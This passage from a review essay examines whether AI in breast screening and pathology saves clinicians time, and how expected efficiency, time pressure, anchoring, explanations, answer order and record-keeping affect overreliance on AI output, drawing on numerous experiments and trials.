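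Other experiments found no saving. *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes AI as a tool for improving both the accuracy and efficiency of mammography. In the first experiment it gives as an example, accuracy rose slightly but reading times were practically the same, at 146 and 149 seconds. Using this example comes close to confusing accuracy with efficiency, which Jongsma and colleagues criticise. In the eye-tracking experiment with 12 screening radiologists described earlier, reading with AI took about a second longer.

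### Saving time by looking less

A clinician who must still decide every case can save time only on work that the AI's output lets her skip. To skip that work without taking the output on faith, she needs to be able to check the output quickly. A mark on an image is quick to check because she can look directly at the spot. An all-clear takes longer, because to confirm that a mammogram shows no cancer she has to search the mammogram, which is the task she hoped to shorten. She saves almost no time if she searches as thoroughly as before, so if she finishes much sooner, she has probably let the all-clear replace part of her search.

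Nearly all screening examinations show no cancer, so most of the time that could be saved is on examinations the AI clears. Most of the promised efficiency therefore depends on radiologists relying on the AI's all-clear. This fits the results of the tomosynthesis experiment, in which radiologists saved more time when the AI's score was lower, up to 30% for the lowest scores. They took an average of 36 seconds to read one healthy woman's examination without AI, and 19 seconds when they could see that it had the lowest possible score.

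Radiologists might also have searched these images just as thoroughly but hesitated less over harmless shadows. Reading times alone don't show which happened. Either way, the radiologist relied on the score for a judgment she would otherwise have made herself.

Clinicians who rely on the AI's all-clear aren't necessarily overrelying on it, since it is nearly always right. But a hospital that counts on the saved time shouldn't also assume that clinicians examine each cleared image as closely as they did before.

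Faster localisation is the clearest exception. Nine of the 18 radiologists in the tomosynthesis experiment had a two-dimensional overview image and could click on an AI mark to go directly to the right slice. Their mean reading time fell by 19%, from 39 to 32 seconds. The other nine lacked these tools and saved only 4%. The groups were made up of different people, whose times varied widely, but the comparison suggests that much of the saving came from less scrolling. A radiologist who reaches a lesion sooner can still judge it for herself. However, localisation is a poor explanation for the 30% saving, because examinations with the lowest scores presumably had few marks to click on.

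Description and measurement are another exception. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the difference between the groups was larger for cancers (221 seconds without AI, 101 with it) than for mammograms without cancer (202 and 112 seconds). If radiologists saved time only by looking less at reassuring images, one would expect a larger difference for the mammograms without cancer. However, every mammogram in the study showed a visible lesion, so radiologists had something to describe even when there was no cancer. They had to record the type of lesion, the breast density and a BI-RADS category. The software outlined the lesion and suggested all three entries, which radiologists could accept or correct.

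Some of these suggestions are much quicker to check than to produce. A radiologist can see at a glance whether an outline follows the edge of a mass, and the software can then measure the diameter. Checking the BI-RADS category is not much quicker than assigning it, because the radiologist still has to judge how suspicious the lesion is. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong categories misled even very experienced radiologists. Bao and colleagues' figures may reflect the same problem, with radiologists accepting some of the software's false alarms. Sensitivity was 95% with AI and 85% without, but specificity was 55% with AI and 64% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

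Paperwork is the easiest case, because software that drafts a report after the radiologist has reached her diagnosis can save typing without influencing her decision, provided she proofreads the draft. Help with paperwork is also closest to what most physicians in the AMA surveys wanted from AI.

MASAI's saving also depends on reliance on the AI, but the screening programme decided how far to rely on it. The programme dropped the second reader for scores from 1 to 9, then followed the women for two years to check whether more cancers had been missed. When a radiologist shortens her own search, nobody has decided how much shorter it should be, and she may not notice that she is doing it. The hospital then can't easily measure whether she misses more as a result.

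### Work that moves elsewhere

Removing readings can create more work at the next step. When readers disagree about an examination, another radiologist or a consensus meeting settles the matter, which is called arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues compared the effects of different protocols:

| How the programme used AI | Change in initial readings | Change in cases needing arbitration |
|---|---|---|
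| To choose between one and two readers (MASAI) | −44% | about 0% |
| In place of one reader (ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden) | −50% | −21% |
| In place of one reader (Australian simulation) | −50% | +305% |
| In place of one reader (simulation with UK and Hungarian data) | −50% | +270% |
| In addition to two readers (ScreenTrustCAD) | 0% | +38% |

In the Australian simulation, arbitration rose from about 5% of examinations to 20%. For every 10,000 women, the programme would avoid 10,000 readings but arbitrate 1,500 more cases. At 50 seconds each, roughly the average in the German AI viewer, those readings would have taken 139 hours. If two radiologists spent two minutes together on each extra case, the extra arbitration would take up 100 of those hours.

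The large increases in arbitration come from simulations, but arbitration fell when ScreenTrustCAD replaced a reader with AI in a working programme. Whether it rises or falls depends partly on the threshold at which the AI flags an examination. A programme that sets the threshold too low will spend much of the saved time discussing the AI's false alarms.

Patients recalled after screening need further imaging and sometimes a biopsy. In the MASAI trial, using AI led to 83 more recalls but 48,444 fewer readings. At 50 seconds a reading, this saved radiologists about 670 hours. Even if every extra recall took a radiologist an hour, most of that saving would remain. The 76 additional cancers detected also create work for surgeons, pathologists and oncologists. Some of this work replaces harder treatment later, but it brings no benefit when the cancer would never have harmed the woman.

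Better accuracy can also reduce later work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's programme, false positives were 2.39% of examinations without AI and 1.63% with it. With AI, radiologists also had a 33.5% lower reading workload and found more cancers. The women were not randomly assigned, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

It is unclear how much the saved time relieves radiologists. Hernström and colleagues expect them to spend it on more complex, patient-centred work, but MASAI measured readings, not how radiologists spent the rest of their day or how exhausted they were. The Norwegian estimate above suggests that even halving screen-reading would only modestly reduce their total workload. Small savings per case are even harder to use. Saving five seconds on each of 100 tomosynthesis examinations frees about eight minutes,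 which a single phone call could take up. But a programme that no longer needs a second reader for most examinations can free a radiologist for a whole session of other work.

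## Whether expecting efficiency causes unwarranted trust

Expecting AI to save time could make a radiologist check its output less, either because she trusts it more or because her time becomes too valuable to spend on checking. Only the first involves unwarranted trust, but she would miss the same errors in both cases.

### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, separates the two. Suppose that a clinician checks an output whenever

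q · d · L > c

Here q is her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the harm an undetected error would do, and c is the burden of checking, in the same units as L. The left side is the harm she can expect to prevent by checking.

If she thinks that 2% of outputs are wrong, that checking reveals half of the errors and that an undetected error does 1,000 units of harm, then checking prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units on average. She will check if it costs her 3 units, but not if it costs 12. Expecting efficiency could lower q, raise c, or do some of each:

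| | Believed chance of error (q) | Harm prevented by checking (q·d·L) | Cost of checking (c) | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| She trusts the AI more | 0.5% | 2.5 | 3 | No |
| Her time becomes scarcer | 2% | 10 | 12 | No |
| A little of both | 1% | 5 | 6 | No |

A one-minute check can become more of a burden if the department has booked another patient into that minute. In the bottom row, neither change alone would have stopped her from checking, because halving q would leave 5 units of benefit against a burden of 3, and doubling c would leave 10 against 6. A little extra trust and a little extra haste could together stop her, so looking for a single cause would be a mistake.

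Now suppose that 2% is also the AI's true error rate. Among 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and a clinician who checks every output finds 10 of the errors. If she stops checking because she now thinks the error rate is 0.5%, her trust is unwarranted and she misses those 10. If she stops because checking now takes too much time, she misses the same 10 even though she is right about the error rate. Counting only missed errors wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Telling her the true error rate would, because she would start checking again in the first case but learn nothing new in the second.

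Clinicians don't actually do this calculation, and their checking ranges from a glance to a complete second search. Still, the general idea has experimental support. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the risk of simply accepting the AI's answer, and that overreliance isn't an inevitable flaw in human thinking. In its five studies, a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

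When the researchers paid more for correct answers, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. In the model, higher pay raises L. It doesn't give participants a reason to think the AI is less accurate, so a change in trust is unlikely to explain the result. Explanations that made the AI's answer easier to verify also reduced overreliance, but only in harder mazes, where finding the route alone took a lot of effort. These results support the idea that effort and reward influence whether people check, but Vasconcelos and colleagues say they did not explore the effects of trust, so how much trust also matters remains open.

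### Short of time and in favour of AI

Expecting an AI to save time may lead clinicians to think it is more accurate. A radiologist with an overlong worklist benefits if the software is right, so she may judge the evidence for it generously. She may also reason that her hospital would not have planned its staffing around the software unless somebody had found it reliable. That inference would be sensible if somebody had, but not if the managers had looked only at the price.

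In the most relevant survey, *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023) questioned members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, and 47 of the 105 members replied. Nearly half of the respondents had never used AI in breast radiology, so their answers mostly reflect what they expected of it. One radiologist hoped for both efficiency and accuracy, writing that AI would "sort out the easier cases, decrease workload, and help to find more cancers".

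Radiologists who had more difficulty finding time to read screening mammograms tended to be more favourable towards AI-supported screening. The correlation was 0.367 (p = 0.013), where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Only 45 people answered the question about time, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Högberg and colleagues also caution that people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

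This fits the suspicion that the promise of relief makes clinicians think well of AI, but a favourable attitude is not the same as trust. Of the 47 respondents, 38 were positive or somewhat positive about AI in screening, yet only 2 preferred to let it read examinations alone. The largest group, 21 respondents, preferred to have it replace one of the two human readers. Thirteen saw a high or somewhat high risk of overconfidence in the AI's assessments, and another 20 were uncertain. Many of these radiologists apparently wanted the software's help but did not want to leave the decision to it.

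The survey also didn't ask how much time respondents expected AI to save them. Someone can be short of time without expecting AI to save any. One respondent described having to go back over benign findings that the AI had marked, which made the work slower and more exhausting.

Surveys of technology acceptance address the question more directly when they measure both how useful people expect a system to be and how much they trust it. But "useful" can mean fast, accurate, or both. A physician who expects software to improve her diagnoses will naturally trust its output, and in that case a correlation between usefulness and trust wouldn't be evidence that expecting speed increases trust. Darla and colleagues asked about efficiency and reliability separately, and the answers were correlated, but clinicians answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show which belief came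 first.

Trust could easily have come before the expectation of efficiency. Suppose two radiologists each have 100 mammograms that the AI has cleared, and each normally spends 40 seconds on a mammogram. One trusts the AI and plans to spend 20 seconds on each, so she expects to save about 33 minutes. The other plans to search every image as carefully as before, so she expects to save no time. A survey of such radiologists would find the same correlation between trust and expected savings as if the expected savings had led to trust. This explanation is especially plausible for screening, where the tomosynthesis reading times suggested that much of the possible saving depends on relying on the AI's all-clear.

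A heavy workload could also produce the whole pattern, because it makes a radiologist hope for relief and independently leaves her less time to check. If the busiest Swedish radiologists missed more of an AI's errors, their favourable attitudes and their missed errors would go together even though neither had caused the other. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review, supports the second half of this explanation. It reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The last two conditions affect clinicians whatever they expect of the software.

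### Praising AI to radiologists before they read

Experimenters can rule out both explanations by deciding at random who is told good things about AI. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) did this in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* with 92 radiologists, about a third from Europe and two-thirds from Iran. Each radiologist read 15 mammograms and chose a BI-RADS category for each breast, making 30 decisions. They could click a button to see the category suggested by what they believed was a real AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong by one or two categories. Participants opened the suggestions for 84% of the mammograms.

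Before they began, some participants watched a video in which experts in medical AI and imaging informatics presented facts about the technology. One version covered its effectiveness and potential, another covered its pitfalls and limitations, and a third covered both. A comparison group watched no video.

Radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The videos did not significantly affect their errors. If praise for AI doesn't change how radiologists use it, a promise of efficiency probably wouldn't either.

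This null result is weak evidence, mainly because the groups were small. The researchers divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups, four to test the videos' effect and three to test different kinds of explanation. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 13 members, who together made about 104 decisions with a wrong suggestion available. Even if the positive video had lowered accuracy on those decisions from 28% to 18%, the experiment would probably not have detected the change.

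How the researchers averaged errors may also have hidden an effect. When they compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, they reported average errors of only 0.06 and 0.05 categories. Since 36% of all decisions were wrong, errors in opposite directions must have canceled out in those averages. The AI's own errors were evenly balanced between too high and too low, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have had an average error of zero, the same as a radiologist who was always right. If the researchers compared the video groups in the same way, even a large increase in reliance could have left the average error unchanged.

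It is also uncertain whether the videos changed anyone's opinion, because the paper reports no measurement of attitudes after them. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a general message about AI may have had little influence compared with the images, suggestions and coloured maps of suspicious areas in front of participants.

One detail hints at an effect. In roughly a hundred decisions, radiologists saw a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category. The group that had watched the purely positive video, one of seven, made only 4% of these decisions, compared with an expected share of about 14%. These radiologists may have been readier to accept the AI's suggestions. But the difference is only about ten decisions, which could come from one or two people, and the researchers looked at many such patterns, so this one could be due to chance. The suggestions were also correct in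 all of these cases, so accepting them would have been the better choice.

Even a clear null result would not have answered the question about efficiency, because the videos covered how well AI works, not how much time it saves. The participants also had little reason to save time, since they took part online when it suited them and had no patients waiting. The same video might have had more influence on a radiologist with 80 examinations left to read.

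### A larger sample, but not of clinicians

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States, enough to detect much smaller effects. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct or contained an error, which the researchers had planted.

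A random half of the participants saw three correct figures first, and the rest saw three wrong ones. If people base their trust on a system's early record, those who saw the errors should have become more suspicious. But both groups did about equally well on the next seven tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. Some may also have missed the early errors.

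A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. More sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

This supports a connection between thinking well of AI and overrelying on it. It doesn't show that the attitude caused the overreliance, since people who like AI may differ from sceptics in ways the researchers didn't measure. The questionnaire also measured attitudes towards AI in general, with no questions about these particular figures.

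The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on the AI's error rate, which was high in the experiment: four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. At that rate, a hypothetical sceptic who accepts 30% of wrong figures and rejects 20% of correct ones would make the right decision 74% of the time. An enthusiast who accepts 40% of wrong figures and rejects 12% of correct ones would be right 72% of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the sceptic would be right in about 80% of cases and the enthusiast in 87%. A hospital using that AI would therefore get worse decisions overall from sceptics, although enthusiasts would still miss more of the AI's errors.

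### When time is short

If expected efficiency increases reliance on AI by making time scarcer, we would expect clinicians to rely on AI more under time pressure, even with no new reason to trust it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in an experiment where pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. For half of the images, the experts saw a ten-second countdown, which made time for checking scarcer but gave them no information about the AI.

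The experts relied on the AI more when they had a countdown. Their average score on the relative reliance scale, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). But they abandoned a correct judgement after a wrong AI prediction equally often, in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

Some of the extra reliance may have been sensible. When the experts worked without AI, their estimates were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points with the countdown and 13.6 without it. People whose own judgement has become less reliable should give more weight to advice from a system that time pressure doesn't affect.

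Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 abandoned judgements without a countdown, and by 27.8 points in the 19 with one. This gap of about 8 points is large, but it could easily have arisen by chance because there were so few cases and the errors within each set varied widely, with standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points. The researchers present these figures as descriptive statistics and did not test the difference.

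A countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure of a busy clinic. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the experiment, points out that real deadlines come from the number of specimens, not from a limit on each one. A pathologist with ten seconds per image gains nothing by finishing in five, but one with a tray of slides to get through finishes her day sooner with every check she skips, so she may be more tempted to skip them. The countdown may therefore understate how much clinicians would overrely on AI if a hospital expected it to save time and increased their caseload to match.

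In the emissions experiment, half of the crowdworkers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those with the extra work let more errors through, as one would expect if people avoid effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, with no clear difference after statistical adjustment.

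The requirement made it more laborious to disagree with the AI, but not necessarily to check it. It may even have encouraged some checking, because a person who looks for the right figure may find that the AI had already given it. Radiologists face a similar imbalance if they can accept a "normal" result with one click but must describe and locate any lesion they find. A radiologist who wants to finish sooner then has a reason to agree with the AI regardless of how much she trusts it.

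Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but it had no consistent effect. This seems to contradict the maze experiments, in which higher pay reduced overreliance. Perhaps the bonus was too small, or participants thought they had little chance of getting it. They may also have been trying already, with some errors too hard for them to find. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. In the model, money raises L, but this has little effect when d is close to zero.

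### How hard the output is to check

The difficulty of checking a system's output may matter more than general work pressure. Lyell and Coiera called this difficulty "verification complexity" in the title of their 2017 review of automation bias. According to Rosbach and colleagues, that review found that wrong output from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. They add that researchers have usually linked automation bias to multitasking but have also observed it in people with only one task. Competing work therefore can't be the whole explanation.

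*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports similar results from an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to what the researchers expected, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased these mistakes. The researchers concluded that helping clinicians check whether an alert is correct is key.

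These results count against the idea that any extra burden makes clinicians rely more on software. They are still compatible with the checking model, because an interruption doesn't necessarily make an alert harder to verify. A drug interaction that takes 30 seconds to look up, for example, still takes 30 seconds after an interruption. A reason to begrudge that time, such as a queue of patients, would raise c. The interruptions may also have been too mild to matter.

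Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite an older study of software that marks nodules on lung scans. Radiologists who saw the marks while reading finished faster than they did without the software, but they missed more nodules. This result is equally consistent with radiologists believing the marks were complete and with their simply wanting to move on to the next scan.

Scarce time is currently a better supported explanation for overreliance than inflated trust. In several of the experiments that randomly varied rewards, effort or time limits, people changed how much they relied on the AI. The case for inflated trust rests on correlations, and the experiment that tried to change radiologists' attitudes was too small to tell. But the evidence for scarce time comes largely from tasks involving mazes and emissions tables, and pathologists under time pressure relied on the AI more without abandoning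 more correct judgements. None of these studies varied the expected time saving by itself, for example by telling some clinicians that an AI was fast while giving everyone the same information about its accuracy. They therefore did not test whether expecting efficiency leads to trust, which is the step Jongsma and colleagues asked about.

### Looking and still agreeing

Both explanations assume that clinicians overrely on AI because they check it too little. Yet in the emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on tables they judged correctly and 55 seconds on those they got wrong. The radiologists in the video experiment didn't seem to rush through the wrong suggestions they followed either:

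| What the radiologist did | Average time per mammogram |
|---|---|
| Saw a suggestion that was too low and chose too low a category | 75 seconds |
| Saw a suggestion that was too high and chose too high a category | 113 seconds |
| Saw a wrong suggestion and chose the right category | 89 seconds |
| Average for all mammograms | 79 seconds |

Radiologists who followed a suggestion that understated how worrying a finding was took about their average time. Those who followed one that overstated it took much longer. These times come from different mammograms, some harder than others, and a long reading isn't always a careful one. Still, they give little sign that radiologists accepted wrong advice without examining the mammogram themselves.

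Anchoring on the AI's suggestion could explain how a radiologist checks properly and still agrees with a wrong suggestion. In the model, anchoring lowers d, the chance that checking reveals the error. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.1 without her noticing, she will keep checking as diligently as before but find 2 of the 20 errors instead of 10.

In the pathology experiment, the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. The experts moved towards the prediction whether this made their estimate better or worse, although less when the prediction was poor. These weights alone don't prove that the experts were biased. But the AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, so time pressure may affect reliance on the AI partly through anchoring. A hurried clinician might check as many outputs as before but be swayed more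 by each one.

In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a radiologist as when they thought it came from AI, so expecting efficiency isn't necessary for such errors. It could still add to them, since the experiment didn't vary what physicians hoped to gain from the advice.

Sometimes the AI only confirms a mistake that the clinician has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 28 pathology experts, using the same task and a similar countdown. Experts were generally more confident when the AI agreed with them, and when its prediction was close to an expert's own wrong estimate, the expert tended to stay closer to the prediction. The countdown increased their overall reliance on the AI but seemed to weaken this tendency. Time pressure may therefore make clinicians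 rely on an AI more heavily and less selectively, including when it contradicts them.

An expert in this situation has done her own assessment and compared it with the AI's. More time or a lower opinion of the software might not help, because she believes she has already checked.

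## What has been tried to match reliance to accuracy

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what clinicians know about an AI's output, when they see it and who will learn that they disagreed with it. Each change also tests an explanation for overreliance. If clinicians overrely because they think too highly of the AI, better information about its accuracy should help. If checking takes too much effort, making the output easier to check should help them catch more errors. And if the AI's answer sways them even while they are checking, hiding it until they have given their own should help.

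### Telling physicians which advice to doubt

After its trial of planted errors, the Lahore group tested whether better information protects physicians from such errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was seriously wrong in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

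In the group's first trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' performance by about 14 points, so the two cues might prevent about half of that drop. But the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval runs from almost none of the drop to nearly all of it.

The traffic light was based on how confident three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated themselves in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. With a benchmark accuracy of 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

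Everyone in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show how much each contributed or whether the gain required both. To find out, the researchers would need two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light. A group whose lights changed colour at random would also be useful, since physicians may have read more carefully just because they saw a warning.

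The benchmark figure probably helped less than the light. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases, and its benchmark accuracy was presumably much higher than 50%, so a physician who matched her trust to the figure would have trusted the advice too much. The figure may still have reminded her that ChatGPT makes mistakes. From the light, she could see which recommendation to doubt. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues had struggled to judge this, even though their overall opinion of their AI was sound. If the light produced most of the gain, the physicians' main problem was telling good advice from bad, and a lower overall opinion of ChatGPT would not have solved it.

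The light may work less well in a clinic. The researchers added the errors to the advice themselves, so the three models were judging mistakes they might not have made. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may well make the same one and rate the advice highly. One of the three raters was also ChatGPT's own model. Physicians might stop noticing orange lights too, because any advice that gets less than three perfect ratings triggers at least an orange light.

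### Explanations for lay people and physicians

An explanation can help someone check an answer, or it can just make the answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

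In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas, with and without the AI. It was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with its help:

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
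| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They had the best overall results because the AI was usually right. Assuming people responded to each prediction as they did here, written explanations would be worse than the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

In one case, the AI misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, and its written explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Lay people can see that the halves differ but may not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too. When they look at the mole, the diagnosis seems to be confirmed, so the explanation raises their trust without helping them find the error. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made a hard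 answer easier to verify.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, regardless of the explanation provided. Medical students doing the same task followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, likewise reports that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians.

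The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians had few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, they would have been right on their own in only about 44 of the roughly 380 cases, across all the physicians, where the AI's prediction was wrong. They also passed over a lot of good advice, since the AI was right about 79% of the time but their first choice was right only 33% of the time with its help. Perhaps they recognised its errors, but they may simply have been reluctant to put any of its predictions first.

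Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, their improvement was 8.1 points smaller with a written explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger, so the difference could be due to chance.

Other studies of skin cancer diagnosis found more benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and that the gain was unrelated to their experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but not their accuracy.

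Researchers often count increased trust as a success. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected trust, and 24 of them reported an increase. Only six measured safety, of which two found a positive effect, two a negative effect, one a mixed effect and one no effect. More trust is an improvement only when the AI is accurate, so the 24 positive results don't show that explanations reduce overreliance.

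### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's should reduce anchoring without giving them a new reason to think the AI more or less accurate. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to see the AI's suggestion either before or after making their own first decision. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share whom the researchers classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Columbia DBMI's description of especially strong deference is based on this result.

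About 19 physicians saw each combination of explanation and order, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The label is also a poor measure of deference, because it applies to anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two such cases wrong. The result is consistent with anchoring but is weak evidence for it.

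Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI, a customised version of GPT-4, analyses a case first. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

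| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Average time, excluding six physicians who departed from the instructions | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |

Physicians scored 75% on their first answers, using conventional resources alone, and 82% after they saw the AI's analysis. No separate group worked without AI, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look at the case.

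The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. That doesn't mean this order is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians generally gained by accepting its advice. An order that made them defer more could raise their scores while leaving them more exposed to the AI's occasional mistakes.

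Physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded the six physicians who hadn't always followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. All six were in the group that answered first, so the comparison without them is no longer fully randomised. Over 20 patients, the extra time would be 19 to 31 minutes.

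Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's analysis takes longer than having them work alone, because they must then read the analysis. It therefore makes sense only if the hospital bought the software for accuracy and not for speed.

The order in which the physician and the AI answer can also affect the AI's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI did. Physicians who answered first had pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case, and the AI sometimes repeated them despite being told to ignore them. A physician could then mistake her own repeated error for independent confirmation. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case without her answer and hiding its result until she has committed to a diagnosis.

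### When the disagreement goes on record

Clinicians may also agree with an AI because disagreement could look bad later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* with six radiologists, excluding one who doubted the cover story. Each radiologist read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", and was wrong about four patients with lung cancer and eight without it.

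In one session the researchers said that the AI's results would not be saved, and in two they said that the results would stay on file. One of those two also had a box around each suspicious area. The table shows the radiologists' error rates on the 12 images that the AI got wrong:

| | Cancers missed (4 patients) | False alarms (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
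| AI result saved | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result saved, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made more errors when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. Trust and lack of time don't readily explain this difference, because saving a result doesn't make it more accurate or quicker to check. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists think agreeing with the AI is legally safer when its findings are on record.

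The difference of 5.5 percentage points is only about two false alarms, though, because five radiologists reading eight images make 40 decisions. The difference in false alarms was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. The decisions also didn't affect real patients or expose the radiologists to lawsuits, so a permanent record may matter more to radiologists at work than it did in the experiment.

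Radiologists also missed significantly fewer cancers with the box, although the AI drew no box on the cancers it missed. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left radiologists more attention for the others. If so, the result supports making AI output easier to check. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images three times, so practice may have helped.

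A team that again included Bernstein tested the legal risk directly in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In the study, 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain CT scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 75% (106 of 142) when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, and 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

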